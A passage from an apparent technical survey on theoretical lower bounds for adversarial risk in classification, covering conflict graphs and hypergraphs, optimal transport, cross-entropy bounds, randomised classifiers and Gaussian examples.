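The cap therefore fits inside a smaller ball of radius ε√(1 − t²). Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the cap takes up at most (1 − t²)^(d/2) of the full ball. For d = 3072, this is (3/4)^1536, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹². The two caps together make up less than 10⁻¹⁹¹ of the volume of either ball, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

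A tester who samples random points from the balls will almost never land in the shared region. But because the centres are exactly ε apart, each clean image lies on the surface of the other's ball, so the attacker can replace the first image with the second. Adversarial risk uses the maximum loss over the perturbation set, so one misclassified point counts as much as misclassifying half the ball. On these two examples, a classifier could score practically 100% under uniform random noise, even though no hard classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy.

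An overlap with zero volume has the same effect. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) place three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and let the attacker move each input by up to 1 in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The three perturbation sets share only the point (0, 0). The attacker can move every input there, so the classifier can only guess among the three classes, and the optimal adversarial risk is 2/3. If the third class moves to (−1 − 1/n, 0), its set no longer meets the others, and the optimal risk drops to 1/3 however large n is. An arbitrarily small error in the position of one data point can therefore change the optimal risk by 1/3. To obtain stable statistics, Kim and Kwon mostly replace the hard limit with a penalty that rises smoothly with the distance moved.

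### Conflicts, changed classes and overlapping distributions

"Overlap" can refer to three situations. One is a conflict, in which the perturbation sets of two examples with different labels share a point. The 2ε condition tests for this using only the positions and labels of the two examples. Adversarial risk assigns the shared point each example's original label, whatever the point looks like. For example, the midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog is a faint double exposure, and there may be no correct answer to which animal it shows.

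A ball can also contain an input whose true class differs from that of its center, even when the perturbation sets of different classes do not intersect. Suppose every negative number belongs to class A and every other number to class B. The dataset contains −0.3 with the label A and 1 with the label B, and the budget is 0.5. The two inputs are 1.3 apart, so their perturbation sets do not intersect, and a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.35 has a robust accuracy of 1. But the attacker can move −0.3 to 0.2, which truly belongs to B. The classifier outputs A there and is counted as correct, while a classifier that switched at the true boundary, 0, would output B and be counted as wrong. Siedel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their noise test, since the class of an altered input becomes less certain the further it is from the original.

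The two situations often occur together. If every input has exactly one true class, the shared point in a conflict can belong to at most one of the two classes, so at least one of the balls contains an input of a different class. The conflict test doesn't identify which ball that is. A budget can also produce no conflicts and still fail to preserve the true class, as in the example with 0.2.

The class distributions themselves may also overlap, so that the same input can occur with either label even at ε = 0. For example, two copies of one photograph with different labels conflict at every budget. Overlap also occurs if two equally likely classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier then switches at 0 and is wrong about 16% of the time without any attack. In the MNIST experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, by contrast, the ordinary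 error can be zero while the lower bound on error under attack is positive once the budget is large enough, so the attack causes all of the unavoidable error.

The distance between class means does not determine whether the distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues discuss an earlier argument that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. That argument relied on normal distributions with means 2r apart in each of many coordinates. Those classes are not r-separated, because the tails of a normal distribution extend infinitely in both directions.

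## The lowest achievable error with two classes

One conflict forces one error, but two conflicts that share an example may also force only one, because a classifier can resolve both by misclassifying the shared example. The minimum number of errors on a dataset therefore depends on which conflicts share examples.

### The conflict graph

We can draw a graph with a node for every example and an edge between every two examples that conflict. With two classes A and B, every edge joins an A example to a B example, so the graph is bipartite. For l2 balls of radius ε, an A example and a B example share an edge exactly when they are at most 2ε apart.

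If an A example and a B example have overlapping perturbation balls, no classifier can withstand every attack on both. A classifier can protect any set of examples without such overlaps by outputting A on the balls around the set's A examples and B everywhere else. In the graph whose edges join the overlapping pairs, the examples left unprotected must therefore include at least one end of every edge, which makes them a vertex cover. The lowest achievable number of errors under attack is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

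Finding the smallest vertex cover is hard in a general graph but easier in a bipartite one. A matching is a set of edges that have no ends in common. Every classifier makes at least one error on each matched pair, so a matching of m edges implies at least m errors. König's theorem, which Dénes König proved in 1931, states that the largest matching in a bipartite graph has as many edges as the smallest vertex cover has nodes. No classifier can therefore make fewer errors than there are nodes in the smallest cover, and the best classifier makes its errors on the examples in that cover.

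The proof also shows how to get the cover from a largest matching:

1. Mark every A example that has no partner in the matching.
2. From each marked A example, follow every edge and mark the B examples at the other end. From each marked B example, follow its matched edge back and mark its partner. Repeat until nothing new turns up.
3. Take the marked B examples and the unmarked A examples.

Every edge from a marked A example leads to a marked B example, and every other edge starts at an unmarked A example, so the set covers all edges. Each member of the set also has a partner in the matching. The unmarked A examples have partners because step 1 marks every A example without one. The marked B examples have partners because otherwise swapping the matched and unmatched edges along the path to one without a partner would produce a larger matching. No matched pair has both its examples in the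 set, because marking the B example also marks its partner. The cover is therefore no larger than the matching.

### Six examples on a line

Suppose class A has examples at 0, 1 and 5, class B has examples at 2, 3.5 and 9, and all six have equal weight. The distances between the classes are:

| | B at 2 | B at 3.5 | B at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 9 |
| A at 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |
| A at 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |

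Comparing these distances with 2ε gives the conflicts at each budget.

| ε | 2ε | Conflicts | A largest matching | Optimal adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 1 with 2, 5 with 3.5 | 1/3 |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 4 | 1 with 2, 5 with 3.5 | 1/3 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 7 | 0 with 2, 1 with 3.5, 5 with 9 | 1/2 |

Raising the budget from 0.8 to 1.3 doubles the number of conflicts but forces no further errors. The new conflicts join 0 to 2 and 1 to 3.5, so they only involve B examples that already had a conflict. The marking procedure starts at 0, the only A example without a partner, then goes to 2, back to 1, on to 3.5 and back to 5. The cover consists of the B examples at 2 and 3.5, and a classifier that outputs A below 7 and B from 7 upwards is wrong only on those two. At ε = 2.0, the attacker can also move both 5 and 9 to 7. All six examples then have partners,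 and no classifier does better than one that always outputs A.

The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of the lowest achievable error. Just below ε = 2.0 there are six conflicts, but the best classifier still makes only two errors. A thousand conflicts force only one error if they all involve the same B example, but a thousand errors if no two share an example. The number of examples that have a conflict is also a poor measure. At ε = 1.3, five of the six examples have one, but the best classifier makes errors on only two.

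A classifier that makes no errors on unaltered data can still have an adversarial risk far above this optimum. The nearest-neighbour rule switches class at 1.5, 4.25 and 7 and classifies all six examples correctly. At ε = 0.8, however, an attacker can push 1, 2, 3.5 and 5 across a boundary, so its adversarial risk is 2/3. Moving the first two boundaries to 1.9 and 4.4 protects 1 and 3.5 and halves the risk to the optimal 1/3, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. At ε = 1.3, no classifier can achieve the optimal risk without losing ordinary accuracy. The smallest cover is then unique, so an optimal classifier must output A on the whole ball around 1. This ball contains the B example at 2, so the classifier gets that example wrong even without an attack.

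### The cost of transporting one class to the other

Bhagoji and colleagues extended this result in 2019 from finite datasets to any two class distributions with equal weight. Their theorem uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material at the lowest total cost. For example, heaps of earth may have to fill a set of holes with the same total volume. A plan specifies how much earth goes from each heap to each hole, and a cost function gives the cost per unit for each route. The optimal transport cost is the lowest total cost of any plan.

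In the theorem, the earth is probability. Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of inputs in the two classes, each with a total mass of 1. A plan is then a joint distribution of pairs (x, x') in which x has distribution P_A and x' has distribution P_B. Probability theorists call it a coupling. The optimal transport cost is

C = min over couplings of E[ c(x, x') ]

In the best-known version, c(x, x') is the distance between x and x'. Bhagoji and colleagues instead set it to 0 if the perturbation sets N(x) and N(x') share a point and to 1 if they do not. Writing R* for the optimal adversarial risk, the theorem states that

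C = 1 − 2R*, or equivalently R* = (1 − C)/2

On the line at ε = 1.3, each example carries a third of its class's mass. An optimal transport plan moves 1 to 2 and 5 to 3.5 at a transport cost of 0, and 0 to 9 at a transport cost of 1 per unit mass. The total transport cost is therefore 1/3, and R* = (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3, as before.

One direction of the proof is short. For any pair (x, x') drawn from a coupling, a classifier can correctly classify at most one member under every attack if the two perturbation sets meet, and at most two otherwise. The number of members it classifies correctly under every attack is therefore at most 1 + c(x, x'). Averaging over the coupling that minimizes the expected value of c shows that the robust accuracies on the two classes add up to at most 1 + C. Since the classes have equal weight, the overall robust accuracy is at most (1 + C)/2, and the adversarial risk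 is at least (1 − C)/2.

The other direction requires a classifier that reaches this bound. The proof uses Kantorovich duality, which states that C is also the largest possible value of E[g(x')] − E[f(x)] over functions f and g that satisfy g(x') − f(x) ≤ c(x, x') for every pair. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best f and g need only the values 0 and 1. Such functions describe a classifier, where f is 1 on the A inputs that an adversary can get misclassified and g is 1 on the B inputs that are classified correctly under every allowed perturbation. The proof finds these functions by following chains of free and costly pairs, much as the marking procedure follows edges. If the classifier must come from a smaller family, such as linear classifiers, (1 − C)/2 is still a lower bound, but the best classifier in the family may not reach it. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal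 couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) also expresses the optimal risk for two classes as a transport cost.

The optimal plan also gives the attacker a strategy. For every pair in the plan whose perturbation sets overlap, the attacker moves both inputs to a point in the overlap, such as the midpoint. In the example on the line with ε = 1.3, the attacker moves 1 and 2 to 1.5, moves 5 and 3.5 to 4.25, and leaves 0 and 9 alone. Both classes are equally common at 1.5 and at 4.25, so any classifier is wrong there half the time. These two points receive four of the six examples, so the risk is at least 1/3.

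This strategy does not depend on the classifier, so even a designer who knew it in advance could not get the risk below R*. With two classes and a free choice of classifier, the optimal risk is therefore the same whoever moves first. The order mattered in the example of Meunier and colleagues because the defender had only f1 and f2 to choose from. An attack designed for a particular suboptimal model may still do more damage to that model than the midpoint strategy does.

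### Computing the bound

For a dataset with the same number of examples in each class, Bhagoji and colleagues compute R* as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every A example and every B example.
2. Replace each distance by 0 if it is at most 2ε and by 1 otherwise.
3. Pair each A example with a different B example so that the total cost is as low as possible. Dividing this total by the number of pairs gives C.

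With 2,000 images per class, the first step computes four million distances. These do not depend on ε, so the same matrix can be used for every budget. The third step is a standard assignment problem, which the authors solved with a routine from SciPy, a Python library. The routine's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of examples per class.

A matching algorithm that works directly on the edges can be faster when conflicts are rare. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) adapts an algorithm that Harel and Mannor developed for comparing two samples statistically. Its running time is at most proportional to k × min(n₁, n₂) × √max(n₁, n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes and k is the average number of conflicts per example. For 5,000 examples per class with 100 conflicts each, this is about 35 million steps.

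Dohmatob draws an edge between examples at most ε apart, which is the right threshold if the attacker must turn one example into the other. If the attacker can move both examples by ε, this threshold still gives a valid lower bound on the error, but the bound may be much too low. For the examples on the line with ε = 0.8, it produces no edges, so the bound is 0 instead of 1/3.

The formula R* = (1 − C)/2 assumes equally likely classes. When the classes differ in size but every example has the same weight, R* is the size of the largest matching divided by the total number of examples. If the weights differ, each edge can carry some probability, as long as the amounts on the edges at each example add up to no more than that example's weight. R* is then the largest total the edges can carry. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, each of the two edges can carry 1/4, the weight of one "plus"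 input, so R* is again 1/2. For general distributions with unequal class weights, Pydi and Jog proved in 2022 that an "unbalanced" transport cost, which compares distributions of different total mass, determines the optimal risk.

These numbers are exact for the dataset used, but they tend to be too low for the distribution it was drawn from. The best classifier for a sample can exploit accidental gaps between its examples, so the sample's R* is on average no higher than the true R*. More data may not correct this quickly, because, as Dohmatob notes, the number of examples needed to estimate the transport cost typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

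### The lower bound on cross-entropy loss

Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A lower bound on 0-1 loss does not give the lowest achievable cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) derives a lower bound on cross-entropy from the same conflict graph.

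For a soft classifier, let q_v be the lowest probability that it gives to the correct class anywhere in the perturbation set of example v. If u and v conflict, the probabilities of the two classes at a shared point add up to 1, so q_u + q_v ≤ 1. These are the only restrictions apart from 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1. Given any values that satisfy them, a classifier can give class A, at each point x', the largest q_u among the A examples whose sets contain x', and give class B the rest. If no such set contains x', class B gets everything. Each example then receives at least its q_v. With p_v for the weight of example v, the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack is therefore the solution of

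minimise Σ p_v × (−ln q_v) subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every conflict

Maximising Σ p_v q_v under the same constraints gives the optimal robust accuracy under 0-1 loss. Because the graph is bipartite, this problem always has a solution in which every q_v is 0 or 1, so a randomised classifier can't beat the best hard one. This isn't guaranteed with three or more classes.

Cross-entropy leads to a different classifier because −ln q_v grows without limit as q_v approaches 0. Setting q_v = 0 for any example would make the average loss infinite, so the best classifier gives both examples in every conflicting pair a positive q_v. When two examples of equal weight conflict only with each other, the best choice is q_v = 1/2 for each, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

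On the line at ε = 0.8, the examples at 1, 2, 3.5 and 5 form two such pairs, while 0 and 9 keep a probability of 1. The average loss is 0.462. At ε = 1.3, the conflicts connect three A examples to two B examples, and the optimal probabilities are 0.6 for each A example and 0.4 for each B example in this group. The average loss rises to 0.561, although the optimal 0-1 risk is 1/3 at both values of ε. At ε = 2.0, every example gets a probability of 1/2 and the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The optimal loss can't go higher when the classes are equally likely, since a classifier that outputs 1/2 everywhere always has this loss.

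The attack also explains the values 0.6 and 0.4. The best attacker at ε = 1.3 randomises and moves examples to the midpoints of all four conflicts. For instance, it always moves the A example at 0 to the point 1, and it moves the B example at 2 there two thirds of the time. The altered inputs at 1 are then 60% A and 40% B, and the same proportions hold at the other three midpoints, so a classifier's outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 match the true frequencies. Rounding these outputs to the likelier class misclassifies the examples at 2 and 3.5, which are exactly the examples in the smallest cover. Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) recover the 0-1 bound by rounding in this way, assigning every tie at 1/2 to the same class.

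The paper's algorithm finds such values by repeatedly splitting the graph. It starts by giving every example a probability equal to its class's share of the data, then solves a linear program that either confirms these values or divides the graph in two. On the line at ε = 1.3, every example starts at 1/2. The linear program does not confirm this value and separates the B example at 9 from the other five. The example at 9 then gets 1, the three A examples get 3/5, and the two remaining B examples get 2/5. The next round confirms the values in both parts.

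In the worst case, each split removes only one node, and the algorithm could take more than 10¹⁵ steps on a dense graph with 5,000 examples per class. In practice, it took tens of seconds on image datasets of this size and was up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver.

Hard and graded classifiers turn out to be two cases of a single family. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, study the losses

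loss_α(q) = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

where q is the probability of the correct class. Setting α = 0 gives the 0-1 loss, 1 − q, and letting α approach 1 gives the cross-entropy. For α below 1, a probability of zero costs only 1/(1 − α), so the best classifier may rule out a class altogether. For α of 1 or more, the cost is infinite. On the line at ε = 1.3, the best probability for the A examples at 0, 1 and 5 is 1 at α = 0, about 0.69 at α = 1/2, 0.6 for cross-entropy and about 0.55 at α = 2. As α increases, the best classifier does less to favour the larger side of a conflict.

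## The lowest achievable error with three or more classes

The list of conflicting pairs determines the optimal adversarial risk for two classes but not for three or more, because three perturbation sets can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. For example, if an attacker can make any two of the images of a cat, a dog and a fox identical, the conflict graph is a triangle, whether or not the attacker can make all three identical. The classifier has to guess among three classes if all three can be made identical, but only between two if they can only be merged in pairs.

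### The conflict hypergraph

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the conflict graph with a conflict hypergraph to record the missing information. A hyperedge can join any number of nodes, not just two. A group of examples forms a hyperedge if they all have different labels and their perturbation sets all share at least one point. With K classes, a hyperedge has at most K members.

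As in the cross-entropy problem for two classes, p_v is the weight of example v, and q_v is the lowest probability that a soft classifier gives to its correct class under attack. At a point shared by all members of a hyperedge, the probabilities of their classes add up to at most 1. The highest robust accuracy of any classifier is therefore the solution of a linear program:

maximise Σ p_v × q_v subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e

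The optimal adversarial risk is one minus this maximum. The two-class construction also attains the optimum here. At each x', it gives each class the largest q_v among that class's examples that reach x'. The examples that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the values add up to at most 1.

### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

Suppose three equally likely classes have one example each, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side s. The l2 balls of radius ε around any two examples intersect when ε ≥ s/2. All three balls share a point when ε ≥ s/√3 ≈ 0.577s, which is the distance from the centre of the triangle to each corner.

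Between these two budgets, the constraints are q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≤ 3, so the robust accuracy, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3, is at most 1/2. Setting every q to 1/2 achieves this bound. A hard classifier must set each q to 0 or 1, and the constraints allow at most one q to be 1, so its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. When ε ≥ s/√3, the constraint q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 limits soft classifiers to 1/3 as well.

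| Budget | Balls that share a point | Lowest risk, soft classifier | Lowest risk, hard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε < s/2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| s/2 ≤ ε < s/√3 | every pair | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| ε ≥ s/√3 | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle range, the best soft classifier gives probability 1/2 to each of the two classes wherever two balls overlap. The best attacker moves each example to one of the two nearest midpoints at random, with equal probability, so that two classes are equally common at each midpoint. A hard classifier does worse because the attacker can see which label it outputs at each midpoint and choose accordingly. The soft classifier has this advantage only if it draws its label after the attacker has acted, and loses it if the attacker can resubmit the same image until the classifier draws a wrong label.

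For three examples, Dai and colleagues give the optimal loss as max(p₁, p₂, p₃, 1/2) when only pairs overlap and as max(p₁, p₂, p₃) when all three sets share a point. These expressions are the optimal accuracies, and the optimal risks are one minus them. If they were losses, equal weights would give 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so a stronger attacker would do less damage. The common point raises the risk only if every class has a weight below 1/2. If one class has a weight of 0.6, always predicting that class is optimal in both cases, with a risk of 0.4.

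### Testing for a common point

A group of l2 balls of radius ε shares a point exactly when some ball of radius ε contains all their centres. Dai and colleagues test this from the distances alone. If D is the matrix of squared distances between the examples and **1** is a vector of ones, the sphere through all of them has radius

r = 1 / √(2 × **1**ᵀD⁻¹**1**)

provided that D has an inverse. For the equilateral triangle, **1**ᵀD⁻¹**1** is 3/(2s²), which gives s/√3 again. If the triangle is obtuse, the centre of this sphere lies outside it, and a smaller ball around the midpoint of the longest side already contains all three corners. Three l2 balls can therefore meet in pairs without a common point only if their centres form an acute triangle.

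Under the max norm, unlike under the l2 norm, perturbation sets that overlap in pairs always share a common point. The sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so each set spans an interval in every coordinate. If every two intervals in a coordinate overlap, the highest lower end is no greater than the lowest upper end, and any value between those two lies in every interval. Choosing such a value in each coordinate gives a point that lies in all the boxes. Three equally likely classes whose sets overlap in pairs therefore have an optimal risk of 2/3 for both soft and hard classifiers.

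### When randomising helps

Besides a missing common point, a ring of conflicts can also let a soft classifier beat every hard one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) describes five equally likely classes arranged in a ring, each of which conflicts only with its two neighbours. If the examples are the corners of a regular pentagon with side s, this occurs for l2 budgets from 0.5s up to about 0.809s, where corners that aren't neighbours begin to conflict. Setting every q to 1/2 is again the best soft solution, with a risk of 1/2. A hard classifier can protect only two of the five examples, because any three corners include two neighbours, so its risk is at least 3/5. Rings like this can also occur under the max norm.

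For a given set of labelled points, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some choice of weights makes the best soft classifier strictly better than the best hard one if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- Some group of examples conflicts in every pair but has no common point.
- The conflict graph contains a ring of five, seven or another odd number of examples in which only neighbours conflict, or the reverse pattern, in which all pairs except neighbours conflict.

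Neither pattern can occur with two classes, because the graph of conflicts is then bipartite. It has no odd cycles, so no three examples can all conflict with one another. This is why randomisation did not help in the two-class case.

The difference can be large. Suppose that K equally likely classes have one example each, all at distance s from one another. A hard classifier can protect only one of them from ε = s/2, so its risk is 1 − 1/K. The soft risk depends on how many balls share a point. Any m of them do so from

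ε = s × √((m − 1)/(2m))

and the lowest soft risk is then 1 − 1/m, where m is the largest number of balls that meet. With ten classes, it rises in steps from 1/2 at 0.5s to 9/10 at about 0.671s, while the hard risk is already 9/10 at 0.5s. While only pairs meet, the difference is 1/2 − 1/K, which approaches 1/2 as the number of classes grows. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct datasets with many examples per class on which the difference comes arbitrarily close to 1/2, for the max norm as well as the l2 norm.

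### Why the best hard classifier is difficult to find

A hard classifier can protect a set of examples if and only if no two of them conflict. Larger hyperedges add no further constraints, because each one contains a conflicting pair. The best hard classifier therefore corresponds to a maximum-weight independent set, which is a set of nodes with no edges between them and the greatest possible total weight.

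For two classes, the matching theorem makes such a set easy to find, but with more classes the conflict graph need not be bipartite. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that any graph can arise as a conflict graph, given enough dimensions and classes. A fast method for finding the best hard classifier would therefore also find the largest independent set in any graph. That problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Dai and colleagues note that even finding a good approximation is intractable in general.

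Allowing fractional values of q turns the search into a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time given the list of hyperedges. The obstacle is obtaining that list, because ten classes of 5,000 examples each produce 5,001¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, groups with at most one member per class.

### Cheaper bounds

Dai and colleagues propose several bounds that don't require the full list of hyperedges. One keeps only the hyperedges with at most m members. Dropping constraints can only raise the maximum in the linear program, so this truncated hypergraph gives a lower bound on the optimal risk. For the triangle at ε ≥ s/√3, keeping only pairs gives a bound of 1/2, while the optimal risk is 2/3. The truncated bound is the exact optimal risk for a game in which the attacker must also show the classifier a list of m classes that includes the correct one. When m = 2, a point shared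 by three classes is therefore no better for the attacker than a point shared by two.

A second lower bound combines the optimal risks of all two-class problems. Let a_ij be the optimal risk when only classes i and j occur, and let P(i) be the share of class i. The bound is the largest value of

Σ_i P(i) × Σ_j s_ij × a_ij

over symmetric tables s of non-negative numbers whose rows each add up to 1. Here s_ij is the chance that the attacker pairs class i with class j and reveals the pair to the classifier. The attacker has to choose the pair knowing only the class, before seeing the image. This restriction can be costly. Suppose each of three classes has two examples, and one conflict joins A to B, another A to C and a third B to C, with no example in more than one conflict. Every classifier then gets half of the six examples wrong. But each two-class problem has only one conflict among four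 examples, so every a_ij is 1/4 and the combined bound is 1/4 too.

The Caro–Wei bound limits the risk from above. Put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. Two conflicting examples never both survive, so the survivors form an independent set. An example with d_v conflicts survives with probability 1/(d_v + 1). Some independent set must be at least as large as the average, so with n equally weighted examples there is a hard classifier whose risk is at most

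1 − (1/n) × Σ 1/(d_v + 1)

This is an upper bound on the best hard risk and therefore also on the best soft risk. Dai and colleagues use a generalisation that favours some examples in the random order. They take the preferences from the solution of the linear program for pairs.

| | Triangle, ε ≥ s/√3 | Pentagon, 0.5s ≤ ε < 0.809s | Three separate conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined two-class bounds (lower) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
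| Hypergraph truncated to pairs (lower) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best soft classifier | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best hard classifier | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Caro–Wei, equal preferences (upper) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The order of the rows holds for every dataset, although neighbouring values can be equal. When the lower and upper bounds are close, as Dai and colleagues found for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at small perturbation budgets, neither larger hyperedges nor randomisation can change the optimum much.

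### Transport among several classes

For two classes, an optimal transport plan paired examples that the attacker should merge. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends this to K classes with a plan that forms groups of up to K examples. The plan is called "multimarginal" because it is a joint distribution of K variables instead of two. A "ghost" element fills the empty places in groups with fewer than K examples. The cost of a group is the highest robust accuracy that a classifier could achieve if the group were the whole dataset, scaled by the number of real examples in it. The attacker looks for the plan with the lowest average cost.

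An equivalent version of the problem describes the attack directly. Let μ̃_i(x') be the amount of probability from class i that the attacker moves to x'. A classifier that knows the attack does best by choosing the most common class at each point. For finitely many points, the optimal risk R* therefore satisfies

1 − R* = min over attacks of Σ_{x'} max_i μ̃_i(x')

The attacker raises the error by moving equal amounts of mass from different classes to the same point. In the triangle with ε between s/2 and s/√3, each midpoint receives 1/6 from each of two classes, so the largest class mass at each midpoint, summed over the three midpoints, is 1/2. Once all three balls contain the centre, the attacker can move all the mass there, and the sum falls to 1/3. García Trillos and colleagues call the attacker's task a generalised barycentre problem, after the problem of finding an average of several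 distributions.

Merging as many classes as possible is not always the best attack. Suppose three examples a, b and c come from different classes and their balls share a point. Each also conflicts with one example outside the triangle abc, and that outer example conflicts with nothing else. If the attacker merges a, b and c, the classifier gets one of them right along with all three outer examples, or four of the six. If the attacker instead merges each inner example with its outer partner, the classifier gets only three right.

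García Trillos and colleagues also prove that the optimal risk is the same whether the attacker or the classifier commits first, if the classifier may be soft. For hard classifiers, the order matters even when the designer can choose any function. In the triangle's middle range, an attacker who commits first can force a risk of only 1/2, while a hard classifier that commits first has a risk of at least 2/3.

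The transport formulation covers continuous distributions and attackers whose penalty depends on distance, while the linear program applies to finite datasets with fixed perturbation sets. But García Trillos and colleagues warn that standard multimarginal solvers for the transport problem can require too much computation beyond four classes, and the solver they used gives only approximate values.

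In 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the theory to other losses and showed that ignoring large groups of classes still gives a valid lower bound. For losses that depend only on the probability of the correct class and decrease with it, the constraints on q stay the same and only the objective changes. A common point can therefore change the optimal risk for these losses even when it does not change the optimal 0-1 risk. If the three corners have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, the optimal 0-1 risk is 0.4 whether or not the three balls share a point. But the lowest cross-entropy is about 0.67 when only pairs overlap, with q = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and about 0.95 when all three share a point, with q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

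### Sudden jumps and estimates from samples

The three-class example of Kim and Kwon uses the l1 norm, but the same jump in risk from 2/3 to 1/3 occurs with l2 balls of radius 1 around the same centres, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The three balls share only the origin, so a classifier can protect only one class, and the risk is 2/3. Moving the third centre to (−1 − 1/n, 0) separates the third ball from the second. For large n, both still overlap the first ball, but a classifier can now protect the second and third classes, which reduces the risk to 1/3.

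The jump goes in only one direction. The slightest movement apart can remove the point that touching closed balls share, but a small enough movement cannot close the positive gap between balls that do not touch. The optimal classifiers can also change abruptly. When the l1 balls all meet at the origin, it is optimal to give each class a probability of 1/3 there. If the third point then moves away from the others by any amount, every optimal classifier gives the third point's class a probability of 0 at the origin.

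Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit on distance with a smooth cost such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. They show that the optimal risk computed from n random examples is then approximately normally distributed around its average over samples, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. That average can still differ from the true risk. A second theorem describes the deviation from the true value, but only after random noise is added to the inputs. Both theorems require the dual transport problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon prove under further conditions for two classes and assume for three or more.

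Their bound on learning from a sample is also weak in high dimensions. If a classifier is optimal on n examples in d ≥ 3 dimensions, its adversarial risk exceeds the true optimum in expectation by at most a constant times n^(−1/d). On 784-pixel images, halving this bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. If the data have a much lower effective dimension, that dimension can replace d, and the bound falls faster as n grows.

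## Overlap between continuous class distributions

Conflicts set a lower bound on the error on a finite dataset, but their existence is much less informative when each class has a density that is positive everywhere, as a normal distribution does. Inputs of both classes can then occur arbitrarily close together, so conflicts exist at every budget, however small. The lower bound then depends on how much probability the attacker can make indistinguishable.

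Let p_A and p_B be the densities of two equally likely classes. Without an attack, the best classifier outputs the class with the higher density at each input, and its error is

½ ∫ min(p_A(x), p_B(x)) dx

The integral measures the area that lies under both density curves. An attacker who moves each input by at most ε changes the two densities, and the best attack makes this shared area as large as possible. Half of this maximum is the optimal adversarial risk R*, which the transport theorem also gives as (1 − C)/2. The attacker can therefore make a fraction 2R* of each class coincide with the other class.

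### Two normal distributions

Suppose the inputs of class A follow a normal distribution with mean μ, and those of class B one with mean −μ. Both have covariance σ²I, which means that each coordinate varies independently with standard deviation σ. Let u be the vector of length 1 in the direction of μ, and let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. To find R*, Bhagoji and colleagues look for an attack and a classifier that give the same error, since both must then be optimal. For an l2 budget ε below ‖μ‖, the argument has two steps:

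1. The attacker moves every A input by ε in the direction −u and every B input by ε in the direction u. The classes keep their shape, but each mean is now only ‖μ‖ − ε from the origin. The best classifier for the shifted classes divides them at the plane through the origin perpendicular to μ, and its error is Q((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ). No classifier can have a lower adversarial risk.
2. The designer uses that same plane, so the classifier outputs A when u·x is positive. An attacker can change the output for an A input only if u·x is at most ε. Since u·x has mean ‖μ‖ and standard deviation σ, this happens with probability Q((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ). By symmetry, the same holds for class B.

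The optimal adversarial risk is therefore

R* = Q((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ) for ε < ‖μ‖, and R* = 1/2 for ε ≥ ‖μ‖

Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can shift both means to the origin, and the two classes become identical. The means are 2‖μ‖ apart, so this happens exactly when the balls around the means touch. For ‖μ‖ = 2 and σ = 1, the formula gives:

| ε | Optimal adversarial risk | Share of each class the attacker can match |
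|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 31.7% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 61.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

The first half unit of budget adds 4.4 percentage points to the error, and the last half unit adds 19.1. The increase grows because few inputs lie near the boundary, while a larger budget also reaches the many inputs in the middle of each class.

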